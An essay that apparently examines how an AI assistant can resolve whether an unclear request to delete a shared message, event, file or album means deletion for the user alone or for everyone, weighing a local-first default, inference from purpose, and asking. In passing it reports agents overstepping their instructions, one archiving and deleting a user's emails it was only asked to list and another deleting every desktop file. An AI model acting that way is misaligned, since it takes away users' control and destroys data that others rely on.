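# Unclear requests to delete shared objects: delete for the user, delete for everyone, or ask

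## One request, two possible deletions

AI assistants can now operate messaging apps, calendars and file storage on a person's behalf, and people ask them to delete things, often ones that other people have too. Suppose a user has sent a text to a group chat with seven other members and then tells the assistant, "Delete that message." The app offers two operations that fit the request. One removes the message from the user's own chat history but leaves it in the other seven members' histories, and the other removes it from all eight. The user has not said which, so the assistant must pick one or ask.

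The two deletions differ very little in software. An assistant acts on an app through tool calls, which are commands made up of an operation's name and the values it needs. The messaging service Telegram uses one command for both deletions. This command, *messages.deleteMessages*, takes a list of messages and an optional flag, "revoke", which extends the deletion to all participants in the chat. Beeper, whose app brings together a person's accounts on several chat networks, has a similar command, *Delete a message*. Setting its optional value "forEveryone" to true requests deletion for everyone where the network supports it, and setting it to false deletes the message only for the user. Beeper (2025) also offers a connector, which runs on the same programming interface, between a user's chats and Claude or other AI tools. The assistant has to translate the user's three-word request into true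 or false.

In a request to delete "that message", the phrase can mean the entry on the user's screen or the message everyone in the group received. The verb is also ambiguous, because app makers have used it both ways. *User Perception and Expectations on Deleting Instant Messages* (Schnitzler, Utz and colleagues, 2018) compared twelve messaging apps and found that "Delete" removed a message from every participant's log in Skype but only from the sender's in Facebook Messenger. People's reasons for deleting vary as well. Some want to free memory or tidy an old conversation, which doesn't require deleting anyone else's copy. Others want to withdraw a text they sent to the wrong person, and deleting only their own copy does little to help.

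A *shared object* is a message, event, file or album that more than one person holds or can see. The *other holders* are the people who have the object, apart from the user asking to delete it. *Local deletion* removes the object only from that user's own view or account, and apps label it "delete for me", "remove" or "leave". *Global deletion* removes it for everyone who holds it, and apps use labels such as "delete for everyone", "unsend" or "cancel the event". Schnitzler and colleagues use "local" and "global" in much the same sense for messages. The *scope* of an operation is the set of people whose copies it reaches.

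*Global intent* is the user's wish, stated or not, that the object be gone for everyone. An assistant that misjudges this intent can make two errors. *Overreach* is deleting the object for everyone when the user wanted it deleted only for themselves. In the group chat, this takes a message away from seven people when the user only wanted it out of sight. *Missed recall* is deleting the object only for the user when they wanted it gone for everyone. The seven people can then still see the message, and the user may not notice because it has disappeared from the only screen they can check.

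### Calendars, files and albums

Other apps also have both kinds of deletion, though they rarely present them as two options. In a calendar, the result depends on who deletes the event. Google's *Delete an event* explains that when the creator of an event deletes it, it disappears from every invitee's calendar. When a guest deletes it, it disappears only from that guest's calendar, and Google tells the organizer that the guest has declined. If the organizer says "Take Thursday's meeting off my calendar," deleting the event could therefore remove it for everyone, when the organizer may only have wanted a clearer view of Thursday.

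Microsoft's programming interface for calendars has the same feature, though an assistant could easily overlook it. The command described in Microsoft's *Delete event* removes an event from one calendar and has no setting for scope. If that calendar belongs to the meeting's organizer, however, the deletion also sends the attendees a cancellation message. A separate "cancel" command lets the organizer add a note to the attendees, but returns an error if an attendee tries to use it. An assistant therefore cannot determine the scope of a deletion from the command alone and also has to know who organized the meeting.

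Ownership determines what deleting a shared file does, much as the organizer's role does for a calendar event. If someone who doesn't own a Google Drive file puts it in the trash, other people keep their access, even after that person empties the trash. If the owner puts it in the trash, Google explains, others can still open the file until it is permanently deleted. The owner's one action first removes the file only for the owner and later for everyone, without any further decision by the owner.

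The two deletions are even harder to separate in shared photo albums. According to Google's *Stop sharing an album & manage settings*, a member of a Google Photos album can leave it, which is the nearest thing to a local deletion, but leaving also removes the member's own photos and comments from the album. The owner cannot leave but can delete the album for everyone. A user who says "Get rid of that album" may therefore want a local deletion that the app cannot carry out without affecting other members.

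### What changes when an assistant does the deleting

When a person deletes a message by hand in WhatsApp, the app prompts them to choose "Delete for me" or "Delete for everyone", as Schnitzler and colleagues describe. Even someone who had never thought about the other members' copies learns from the prompt that there is a choice to make.

An assistant takes the place of that prompt. It turns the user's sentence into a command and, if the sentence doesn't specify, fills in whether to delete the message for the user or for everyone. If it then reports only that the message is gone, the user never learns that there was a choice.

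A deletion can also go ahead without anyone choosing whom it affects. Telethon, a Python library that programmers use to control Telegram accounts, has a deletion function that sets "revoke" to true by default. Its documentation warns that this is the opposite of what Telegram's official apps do. An assistant that calls the function without setting the value will delete the message for the whole group. Connectors for AI tools are built on such libraries. *Telegram MCP server*, which opens a user's full Telegram account to AI tools such as Claude, runs on Telethon, although a connector's developer can set a different default. A similar accident is possible with Beeper's interface, since a sample deletion command from Beeper omits "forEveryone".

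Some tool lists contain only one of the two deletions. Apple's *Messages* lists the standard actions through which a messaging app can work with Siri, Apple's voice assistant: drafting, sending, editing and unsending a message, and marking it as read or unread. Unsending is the only one that removes a message, so the standard set has no action for clearing a message from just one phone. Telegram has business bots, programs that answer messages on a user's behalf and that can include AI assistants. These bots cannot delete a message just for the user, because the command fails unless they set "revoke". In both cases an engineer fixed the scope of the deletion before the user asked for anything. If local deletion were the right choice, the assistant would have to tell the user that it could not do it.

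### Two kinds of question

An assistant that is unsure can ask the user two kinds of question. A *scope question*, such as "For you or for everyone?", clarifies which deletion the user means. A *permission question*, such as "May I delete this message for all eight people?", seeks approval for an action that is already clear.

The distinction follows one that *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) draws for AI agents in general. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. "Which of the two final_report.pdf files do you mean?" requests a fact, while "May I permanently delete this file?" asks for permission. Pochampally separates the two because they call for different fixes. An agent may have all the facts but lack approval, or have approval for a task whose details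 are still unclear.

The two also differ in what a "yes" resolves. Pochampally let agents attempt some of the scenarios with simulated tools and replied with a plain go-ahead whenever an agent stopped to ask. That reply resolved simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but mixed questions far less reliably. The group chat shows why. If the assistant asks "Shall I delete this message?" and the user says yes, the exchange feels like a safeguard, but the assistant still does not know whose copies to remove.

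A permission question can resolve the ambiguity if it names the scope. If the agent asks "Delete this for all eight people?" and the user says "yes," the agent knows which deletion the user wants. A "no" is harder to interpret, because the user may want to keep the message or may want it deleted only from one screen. People also can't always easily tell the two kinds of question apart. Three computer science students independently labeled Pochampally's scenarios, and they agreed more about whether the agent should act at all (0.543) than about which of the four responses was right (0.437). These scores correct for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect.

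Apple's developer tools have one function for requesting confirmation of an action and another for having the user choose among several values for a setting. Apple's *requestDisambiguation(among:dialog:)* documents the second, which a developer could use to ask whether to delete a message for the user or for everyone. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explains that without such extra work, Siri may automatically confirm actions with side effects, such as deletions, and may also ask the user to choose between entities. The user can then identify which message to delete without specifying who it should be deleted for.

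Recent products have put most of their effort on shared objects into confirmation. Apple's *App Intents updates* lists a feature from June 2026 that lets an app declare who owns an item, so that the system can prompt for confirmation before a destructive action on something shared or public. OpenWork Labs' *Delete a selected Outlook calendar event*, which documents a deletion command for Microsoft 365 calendars, requires the user's explicit confirmation and warns that deleting an organizer's meeting can send cancellations to attendees. Both are requests for permission to delete. Whether they also settle the scope of the deletion depends on how much of that warning the user sees in the prompt.

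### Three answers and two examples

There are three main positions on what an assistant should do when a request to delete a shared object is unclear. Under the *local-first default*, the assistant deletes the object only for the user unless something shows that the user meant more. A rival view is that it should infer from the circumstances whether the user wants the object deleted for everyone and, if so, do that. The third position is that it should ask the user which deletion they mean before it deletes anything.

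Two cases show how these positions differ. In one, the user has just posted a complaint about a coworker, meant for a friend, in a group chat that the coworker reads. A minute later the user says, "Delete that message." The message is still within the app's *recall window*, the time after sending during which the app allows global deletion, and some members of the group may not have seen it yet. Signal's *Delete for everyone* introduces that messaging app's global deletion feature with nearly the same situation, a message accidentally sent to the wrong chat.

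A user owns a Dropbox folder from a project that ended two years ago and shares it with several former colleagues. The user is running out of storage and says, "Delete the old project folder." According to the University of Michigan's *Dropbox* instructions, the owner can remove the folder from their own account, unshare it and let the other members keep a copy, or unshare it without letting them keep one. The request doesn't show whether the colleagues still open the files or whether the user has considered the colleagues.

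People get this second case wrong by hand, in both directions. On Dropbox's user forum, a folder owner, weaselenterprises, described deleting a shared folder and finding more than a year later that it still appeared in other members' accounts. After another attempt, the owner hoped it was gone but could not verify this without asking some 50 people. In *Removing a shared folder from my account*, Kay11R, whose storage was nearly full of shared files, wanted to remove one folder from only their own account, without involving the person who had shared it. A reply warned that deleting a folder inside the shared folder would delete it for all members. Either user might have asked an assistant to "delete the shared folder."

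## The case for the smallest deletion

Four arguments support the local-first default. They rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and still accept the default because of another.

### Unequal losses

Suppose the assistant deletes the group-chat message only for the user, who wanted it gone for everyone. The user can say so, and the assistant can usually delete the other seven copies. If the assistant instead deletes the message for everyone when the user only wanted a tidier screen, it usually can't restore the message to the other seven people's histories. When the assistant can't tell which deletion the user wants, it should delete only the user's copy, because a mistake there is easier to correct.

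An assistant can extend a deletion that was too small, but a deletion that was too large may destroy copies that people valued. The argument for deleting locally rests on this difference and doesn't assume that users rarely want global deletion. Let *p* be the probability that this user wants global deletion, *O* the harm of deleting globally when the user didn't want that, and *M* the harm of deleting only locally when the user wanted global deletion. Deleting globally has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *O*, and deleting locally has an expected harm of *p* × *M*. Local deletion therefore has less expected harm whenever *p* is below *O* / (*O* + *M*). If *O* is nine times *M*, the assistant should delete globally only when it is more than 90% sure that the user wants it to.

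*M*, the harm from a missed recall, is hard to estimate because it depends on how often users notice the error in time to correct it. Suppose, for illustration, that overreach does 20 units of harm, an uncorrected missed recall also does 20, and a corrected one does 1. If users catch nine errors in ten, the average missed recall does 2.9 units of harm, and the assistant needs to be 87% sure before it deletes globally. If they catch only two in ten, the average rises to 16.2 and the threshold falls to 55%, which removes most of the advantage of the local-first default.

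The argument works well for the old Dropbox folder, because its owner can remove it from their own account today and from the former colleagues' accounts next month, and the delay does almost no harm. It is weaker when a user has posted a complaint about a coworker, because the user may have only minutes before the coworker reads it. No deletion can undo that, so deleting too little may be as permanent a mistake as deleting too much. The argument is weaker still in apps where deleting something locally prevents the user from deleting it for everyone later.

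### The people who did not ask

Another argument for the local-first default is that missed recall mostly harms the user, who worded the request and can clarify it. Overreach harms people who had no part in the conversation with the assistant and may not know about it. The former colleagues may still use files from the project folder in their current work. A member of the group chat may be keeping a message as a record of what the group agreed. If the complaint is one of several, the coworker may need it to support a claim of harassment, and that is also when the sender has the most reason to want it gone.

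This argument assumes that the other holders have a legitimate interest in their copies and that the assistant can't reliably judge that interest from inside the user's account. That interest doesn't have to be a right. Many apps let people unsend messages without the recipients' consent, and a user who says "delete it for everyone" is using a power the app gave them. A defender can still hold that an assistant shouldn't delete the other copies unless somebody has decided that they should be deleted, which an unclear request doesn't show.

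How much this matters depends on the object. People build on a shared folder over the years, but nobody has come to rely on a message sent a minute ago. Other people's interests can also favor deleting the object for everyone, as when the user accidentally posts a friend's home address in the group.

### Power and permission

An assistant with access to a messaging account can delete messages for everyone, but access alone does not mean the user has permitted it to delete this message for everyone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction for AI agents in general in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, where an agent's ability to delete the files in a workspace does not give it permission to do so.

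Zhang and colleagues open with a woman named Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which messages in her work inbox she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list but also archives several threads and deletes a handful of emails. Emily finds that the deleted emails were only promotions. Zhang and colleagues still treat this as a failure, because an agent that exceeds its instructions weakens the user's control and trust even when it does no harm. On this view, deleting a message for everyone without the user's authorization is wrong even if no one else who has it misses it.

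Conventional software sets definite limits on authority, since an access-control system either permits an operation or blocks it. Users authorize AI agents in ordinary sentences, which are much less exact.

However, Emily's case is easier than the group chat because she asked for no deletion at all, whereas the user in the group chat asked for one in words that can cover both operations. Someone who favors inference could reply that the user authorized a global deletion and simply put it briefly. To answer this, the defender needs the further premise that when a request has two plausible readings, the assistant has clear authority only for what both include. The message disappears from the user's own chat on both readings of "delete that message", but from the other seven members' chats on only one, so the two readings share only the local deletion.

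That premise is reasonable for most messages, but deleting for the user isn't always part of deleting for everyone. A user might want to withdraw a message from the group but keep a copy as a record, and then removing the user's copy is unauthorized. Deleting only for the user can also affect the other members, as leaving a Google Photos album does.

### Keeping the choice open

The fourth argument comes from economics. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the choice between preserving a natural area and developing it when development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain. A planner who preserves the area can still develop it later, after learning more. Arrow and Fisher showed that a planner who overlooks this advantage will develop too readily, even if the planner is not averse to risk. Claude Henry reached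 a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. Economists call the extra value of keeping the other choice available *option value*.

An assistant faces a small version of the planner's problem. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the user wants the object deleted for everyone, and count only what happens to the other holders' copies. Deleting them gains 10 units if the user wants that and loses 10 if not, so deleting globally now has an expected value of 4. That beats leaving the copies alone forever, which is worth 0. But the assistant can also delete locally now and delete the rest later if the user turns out to want that. If the user will make this clear within a minute, and the delay reduces the value of a wanted global deletion by 1 unit, waiting is worth 0.7 × 9, or 6.3. By deleting globally at once, the assistant would give up 2.3 units of option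 value.

In this example, a wrong global deletion loses no more than a right one gains, so the argument can hold even where the losses are equal. But it does require the assistant to learn something while the choice is still open. If the user never mentions the message again, deleting locally is worth 0 and deleting globally is worth 4. The option to delete globally ends when the recall window closes, and it loses value before then as more members read the message.

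Between about 2017 and 2020, researchers working on "low-impact" agents formalized a similar idea, though this work is now mostly history. Their agents learned by trial and error to collect rewards in small simulated worlds. In *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues (2018) subtracted a penalty from the reward when an agent made states of its world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, Alexander Turner and colleagues (2020) penalized actions that changed how well the agent could pursue a range of other goals. Both methods measured what the agent itself could still bring about. In a shared chat, the people who lose options are mainly the other holders, so neither penalty measures the full harm of deleting too much.

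### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the newest version on October 29, 2026. The document is now organized around five values. The first is faithfulness to human intent, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, describes as understanding what people want instead of following their instructions word for word. Taken alone, that value would favor an assistant that infers from an unclear request that the user wants the object deleted for everyone.

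OpenAI also warns against taking inference too far. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise things the user may have overlooked, without treating its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. An assistant that expects the user to regret the complaint could therefore suggest unsending it. But this doesn't settle how to read "delete that message" when it may already be a request to unsend, because the assistant would then be interpreting a decision rather than predicting one.

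The previous version gives more detail on OpenAI's thinking about side effects and irreversible actions. OpenAI (2025) told its models to prefer approaches that are easily reversible and cause little disruption to users and "non-users", a group that would include the other holders. When a user's goals are unclear, an agent should minimize the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding, which is very close to the argument from unequal losses. When intent is unclear, the model should offer a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate".

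That version also describes a well-known kind of mistake, in which the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI used this example of a misunderstood task in a list of risks that it has since reorganized. The desktop belongs only to the user, so the assistant's error is deleting too many files. If an object is shared, the assistant can also make the mistake of deleting the right object for too many people.

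In a longer example from the same document, a user asks the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. OpenAI recommends a reply that proposes archiving the promotions, so that the user can recover them, and asks whether that sounds good. Because the assistant waits for the user to agree before taking even this smaller step, the example supports asking first as much as it supports the local-first default.

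Mowshowitz considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but the guidance on side effects has changed from a root-level rule, which users cannot override, to a user-level default. A user can override the default explicitly, but context alone doesn't displace it. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm in the new version includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

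Guidance on side effects doesn't settle what "delete that message" means. The loss of seven other copies is a side effect if the user wanted a tidier screen, but it is the purpose of the request if the user wanted to withdraw the message. When an assistant doesn't know which the user wanted, the guidance mostly favors the smaller deletion. The guidance describes intended behavior, and Constantin reports OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

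### When a local deletion fails silently

A mistaken local deletion looks to the user exactly like a successful global one. The user who posted the complaint sees it vanish, assumes the coworker will never read it, and puts the phone away while the recall window runs out. The cautious choice has left this user worse off than no deletion, which would have kept the message on the screen as a reminder to act.

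Defenders reply that the assistant must say exactly what it removed and what remains. "Message deleted" is true but misleading. A better report would be: "I removed the message from your chat. The other seven members can still see it. I can delete it for everyone until 3:40 if you'd like." The user then knows that other copies remain and when the deadline is, and can request the larger deletion with a one-word reply. This also fits OpenAI's advice that a model making a safe guess should state its assumptions.

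With a report like this, deleting locally by default compares well with asking. A user who wanted the message gone for everyone has to send one more reply, as they would after a question about scope, but a user who wanted a local deletion doesn't have to reply at all.

The report only helps if it is accurate and the user reads it. An assistant that leaves the scope to a connector's default setting may not know which deletion it performed, so it can't honestly say what remains. A user who gave the assistant 20 chores may not read the line about the fourteenth until that evening. In the calculation above, the report protects the user by raising the share of errors they catch, but in these cases it would hardly do so. An unanswered question would at least leave the message in view and the task visibly unfinished. The reply to this objection is weak when the message is recent and the user isn't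 watching.

### When the smaller act misses the point

The other serious objection is that the smaller act may be useless. Removing the complaint only from the user's phone doesn't stop the coworker from reading it. If the aim is to do as little as possible, archiving the chat is smaller than deleting the message, and doing nothing is smaller still. Research on low-impact agents has the same problem, since an agent penalized heavily enough for changing things will do nothing.

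A defender can answer that the assistant should choose the smallest act that would fulfill the request on a reasonable reading. The guidance on side effects has a similar limit. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents reversibility and restraint as considerations to balance against other objectives, such as "completing the task quickly and effectively".

This limit rules out doing nothing. It also rules out deleting the object only for the user when their words exclude that, as in "I sent that to the wrong chat, delete it" or "Delete it before she sees it." These requests are clear, so they don't need the default. The default also shouldn't apply when deleting the object for the user would prevent them from later deleting it for everyone. In that case, the option-value argument no longer favors the smaller deletion, so the assistant should ask before deleting anything.

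Defenders of the smallest deletion can disagree about how much evidence should override that default. Suppose a user sends a complaint insulting a coworker to a group that includes the coworker, and a minute later says "Delete that message." Under a strict version, the assistant considers only what the user has said, either in the request or as a standing instruction such as "When I say delete, I mean for everyone." Without such an instruction, it deletes the message only for the user and promptly reports that it did so. Under a looser version, the assistant also considers the circumstances and deletes the message for everyone, which makes it little different from an assistant that infers the user's purpose. The strict version is easier for users to predict, but sometimes the coworker will read the complaint before the user can read the report and ask for a wider deletion.

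## The case for acting on the user's evident purpose

People ask for a deletion for a reason, and often only one of the two operations will do what they want. The situation may therefore make the scope clear even when the word "delete" doesn't. Supporters of inference conclude that the assistant should work out the purpose of the deletion and choose the operation that achieves it.

The user who has just posted the complaint about a coworker is worried that the coworker will see it. Removing only the user's own copy wouldn't prevent that, so the request makes sense only as a request to delete the message for everyone. If the user had handed the phone to a friend and said, "Delete that message," the friend would have deleted it for everyone, and anything less would have baffled the user.

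Supporters of the local-first default hold that an unclear request authorizes only what both readings include. Those who favor acting on the user's evident purpose reply that this request has only one plausible reading. Deleting locally removes the one copy that was doing no harm, so it isn't a cautious first step toward what the user wants.

People also make this mistake by hand. Firstpost's *What is WhatsApp's 'undo delete for me' feature?* (2022) describes a five-second undo for people who tapped "Delete for me" when they meant "Delete for everyone", which WhatsApp introduced by saying "We've all been there". Novak (2019), in *Telegram privacy fails again*, complained that Telegram left the checkbox for deleting the other person's copy unticked by default, so anyone who accidentally deleted only their own copy could never remove the other one. Neither source measures how often this happens,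 but where an app works as Novak describes, the user can't correct the smaller deletion.

### From the words to the wish

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice gave an influential account of how listeners work out what a speaker means from what the speaker says. He proposed that people in a conversation generally follow a Cooperative Principle, contributing what the purpose of the exchange requires at each stage. More specific maxims require them to give enough information but not too much, to say only what they believe and have evidence for, and to be relevant and clear.

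A *conversational implicature* is something a speaker means without saying it, which the listener can work out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. In one of Grice's examples, a driver says, "I am out of petrol," and a passerby answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passerby hasn't said that the garage is open. But the remark would be irrelevant unless the passerby thought it might be, so the driver can infer it. An assistant can reason about the complaint in much the same way:

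1. The user has asked for the message to go, and nothing suggests that the request is idle.
2. Deleting only the user's copy would not keep the coworker from reading the complaint, so the request has a point only if the user wants every copy gone.
3. The user can expect the assistant to see this, because both know where the message went and when.
4. The user has said nothing to block the inference, such as "just on my phone".
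5. The user therefore means a global deletion.

Grice framed the maxims around exchanging information and noted that the scheme would have to be broadened to cover directing other people's actions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, what people convey by issuing imperatives falls outside Grice's technical term but resembles implicature in many important ways. It is debatable whether the user implies or states the scope of the deletion. If "delete" has two meanings, choosing between them is part of working out what the user said, as with Grice's sentence "He is in the grip of a vice," which can describe a bad habit or an accident with a tool. In either case, the assistant needs to consider the user's purpose.

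Grice also compared conversation with practical help, which is closer to an assistant's job. Someone who is mending a car and needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. An assistant does too little if it deletes only one copy of the complaint, and too much if it deletes a folder from everybody's account to free space in one.

The inference works only if the speaker and listener both have the relevant facts and each assumes that the other has them. An assistant that can't see who belongs to the group doesn't know that the coworker is in it, so the inference fails at the third step.

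### Cues to what the user wants

| What the assistant can check | Suggests global intent | Suggests local intent |
|---|---|---|
| Verb | "unsend", "take back", "cancel" | "clear", "hide", "tidy up" |
| Stated reason | "before she sees it" | "my phone is full" |
| Time since sending | a minute or two | months or years |
| Author | the user | someone else |
| Recipient | the wrong person or group | the one the user intended |
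| Role in an event | organizer | guest |

The user's stated reason is the best cue, because the assistant can check which operation would achieve it. Deleting only the user's copy of a message frees space on their phone, for example, but doesn't stop others from reading it. The verb can be nearly as useful. "Unsend" and "take back" mean undoing a message's delivery to its recipients, and "cancel" means calling off a meeting for everyone. Even an assistant that strictly defaults to deleting only the user's copy could treat these verbs as stating the scope.

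The other cues only make some purposes more likely than others. A user who wants a message gone a minute after sending it is probably reacting to that message rather than clearing clutter, which takes longer to build up. People can regret and withdraw their own messages, but they often delete other people's just to stop seeing them. If a message went to the wrong person, the user is more likely to want it deleted for everyone, and doing so by mistake would cause less harm because the recipient probably had no use for it.

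Organizing an event is weaker evidence that the user wants to delete it for everyone. Only the organizer can cancel the meeting, but they may just want to remove it from their own calendar. The date helps here, since a meeting that has already taken place can't be canceled.

Several weak cues together can make a good case, but they overlap. A message sent to the wrong chat is usually also recent and the user's own, so an assistant that counts these as three independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

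### Passwords, files and meetings

Deleting a message only for the user can fail to protect a secret, just as it can fail to prevent embarrassment. Suppose a user pastes a password into the group chat and says, "Delete that." A local deletion leaves the password with seven people. Even deleting it for everyone may come too late, because recipients may already have read the message, saved a screenshot or backed up the chat (Truță, 2019, *WhatsApp "Delete for Everyone" feature potentially puts user privacy at risk*). An assistant that understands the user's worry would delete the message for everyone and suggest changing the password.

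An accountant who mistakenly puts one client's tax return in a folder shared with another client might say, "Delete that file." The accountant wants the second client to lose access but probably still needs the return. The right action is then to remove the second client's copy and keep the accountant's, which is neither deleting for the user nor deleting for everyone. The first client also has a strong interest in this, even though they don't hold the misplaced copy.

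A meeting organizer might tell an assistant, "Delete my three o'clock, I'm sick." Deleting the event only from the organizer's calendar would leave the attendees waiting in a meeting room. Deleting it from everyone's calendars without telling them might do the same. The organizer wants the attendees to know the meeting is off, so the assistant should use a command that sends a cancellation.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

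Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behavior the company intends for its AI models. It says Claude should identify what people are asking for, "interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally". Giving only one word to a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may be too literal, since they may want several to choose from. A user who asks for help with an essay's flow probably doesn't want its content changed. By the same standard, deleting only the user's own copy of a password they posted to a group is too literal, and deleting former colleagues' files to free up one person's storage is too liberal.

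Claude should also consider the user's "final goals", meaning the motives behind a request, and standards the user might not mention because they seem obvious. When Claude fixes one bug, Askell and Carlsmith want it to point out others it notices but not necessarily fix them. Suggesting a new password without changing it follows the same pattern. Keeping the accountant's original tax return is a standard a user wouldn't think to state.

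Anthropic's guidelines limit how far Claude should act on a user's evident purpose. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and it should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. OpenAI's Model Spec contains a similar warning about assumptions. The faults Anthropic lists include asking more clarifying questions than a simple task needs, taking actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, and doing a watered-down version of a task without telling the user why. Deleting a message only for the user, without saying so, comes close to the last of these when the user wanted it gone for everyone.

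Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, which favors inferring what the user wants over applying a default. But they think rules make the most sense when mistakes are so severe that predictability becomes critical. The two camps disagree about whether deleting other people's copies is that severe, and the answer is surely different for a minute-old message and a shared archive.

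### Telegram's 2019 change

Telegram gives users unusually broad power to erase messages that other people hold. Until March 2019, users could unsend only their own messages, and only for 48 hours. Telegram then announced in *Taking Back Our Right to Privacy* that either person in a private chat could delete any message for both, whoever had sent it, with no time limit and "without leaving a trace". Either could also erase the entire chat from both devices in two taps. Telegram still advertises the feature in Apple's App Store.

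Durov, Telegram's founder, gave privacy as the reason. People exchange millions of messages over the years, and most remain in the inboxes of former friends and colleagues. Someone can take an old message out of context decades later. For example, a hasty text to a girlfriend at school could resurface when its author runs for mayor. Durov acknowledged that people might misuse the feature but thought that control over one's "digital footprint" mattered more.

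If Durov is right, the age of a message is a poorer cue to what the user wants than it seems. The future candidate for mayor wants a ten-year-old text gone from the other person's phone, and deleting only their own copy would achieve nothing. But this argument is about messages the user wrote, and it is a much weaker justification for erasing the other person's messages, which Telegram also allowed.

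Critics objected that one person could now rewrite a shared history. 9to5Mac (2019) quoted a reporter for The Verge who tried the feature and found that it left no sign that a message had existed. The reporter pointed out that a malicious user could remove context and misrepresent what someone had said. Quartz's *Sent nudes?* mocked up an example in which the cartoon character Squidward asks SpongeBob a series of questions and then deletes selected messages, so that SpongeBob seems to have agreed to close the restaurant where they work. When the news site TechCrunch criticized the change, Telegram pointed out that it affected only private chats.

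Durov then polled his followers on the update, and 56% chose "Awesome, keep it up!" while 44% chose "Awful, take it back". The poll also covered other privacy changes, and people who follow Telegram's founder aren't typical users. Still, that much disapproval from a friendly audience is a reason not to assume that people on the other side of a chat accept such deletions just because the app permits them.

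### When deletion conceals something

Deleting a shared object for everyone removes copies that other people may need. When Apple announced in 2022 that users would be able to edit and unsend iMessages, 9to5Mac (2022) called this useful for a message sent to the wrong thread but warned that an abuser could send something nasty, wait until the victim had seen it, and then delete it. iDrop News' *Unsend iMessage Feature in iOS 16 Raises Safety Concerns* reported that Michelle Simpson Tuegel, an attorney who represents survivors of sexual harassment and assault, wrote to Apple's chief executive to object. The law firm C.A. Goldberg, in *You need to know about Apple's new update*, advised victims to screenshot threatening messages as soon as they arrive.

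Losing a single message can matter even when others survive. Australia's eSafety Commissioner advises people collecting evidence of online abuse to save the full conversation, not just the abusive comment. WESNET, an Australian group that works on technology and domestic violence, concluded in *New edit and unsending features for the forthcoming iOS16* that the features could be misused but were less worrying than they might first appear.

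An abuser can give exactly the same cues as an embarrassed user, which is a serious problem for inference. Someone who unsends a threat after two minutes also wrote the message, sent it recently and has an obvious reason to want it gone. Even if the assistant correctly infers what this person wants, it can't tell from these cues whether it should help.

A global deletion can also hurt the user who wanted it. In *Fast v. GoDaddy.com LLC et al* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona granted part of a request to penalize Kristin Fast, who was suing GoDaddy for discrimination, over lost evidence. According to eDiscovery Today's *Adverse Inference Sanctions Among Several Issued by Court* (2022), the disputed material included 109 Facebook Messenger messages that Fast had unsent. The penalties included an instruction that lets jurors assume missing evidence was unfavorable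 to the person who destroyed it. *Messaging Apps Raise Tricky E-Discovery Issues*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Fast later dropped the claims and paid GoDaddy $10,000. An assistant that took "delete that message" as a sign of embarrassment and deleted it for everyone could get a user into the same trouble. A local deletion would leave the other person's copy, though it wouldn't necessarily be safe, since GoDaddy also complained about the lost contents of Fast's iPhone.

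Supporters of inference can fairly reply that these harms follow from global deletion however the user words the request. Someone who says "delete it for everyone" can also be using deletion to hide a threat. Working out what a person wants is separate from deciding whether to help, so an assistant that sees a threat or a legal dispute in the conversation should take that into account even when the request is clear. This reply answers only part of the objection, because when a request is unclear, the assistant rather than the user chooses to remove the other copies, and it may destroy evidence that nobody asked it to touch.

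### When deletion draws attention

In some apps, deleting a message for everyone can draw attention to what the user wants to hide. WhatsApp replaces the message with a notice that someone deleted it, as Schnitzler and colleagues describe. In a busy group, the coworker might have scrolled past the complaint, but a deletion notice may make them wonder what the message said. If everyone has already read the complaint, deleting it for everyone gains the user little and shows that they regret it.

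The notice is usually less embarrassing than an unread insult, and it hardly matters when the message contained a password. The objection is stronger for a mildly awkward message that nobody has answered. An assistant that considers the user's purpose would have to count the notice as a drawback, and could suggest an apology instead when the message has already caused harm.

### When the guess about motive is wrong

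A listener can reason as Grice describes and still reach the wrong conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls one version of this problem "overgeneration". Someone who says "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all of them do, and the standard explanation is that the speaker would have said "all" if that were true. But the same reasoning would show that the speaker means "not several", which people hardly ever mean by "some". The reasoning seems convincing for "not all" only because we already know that's what the speaker means.

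Requests to delete have the same weakness. If a user knows that the app offers "Delete for everyone" but says only "delete", the assistant could reason that they would have added "for everyone" if they had meant it. Grice's maxims then support deleting the item only for the user, whereas the argument from relevance supported deleting it for everyone in the case of the complaint. Choosing between the two arguments requires some prior knowledge of what people in this situation usually want, which Grice's theory doesn't provide.

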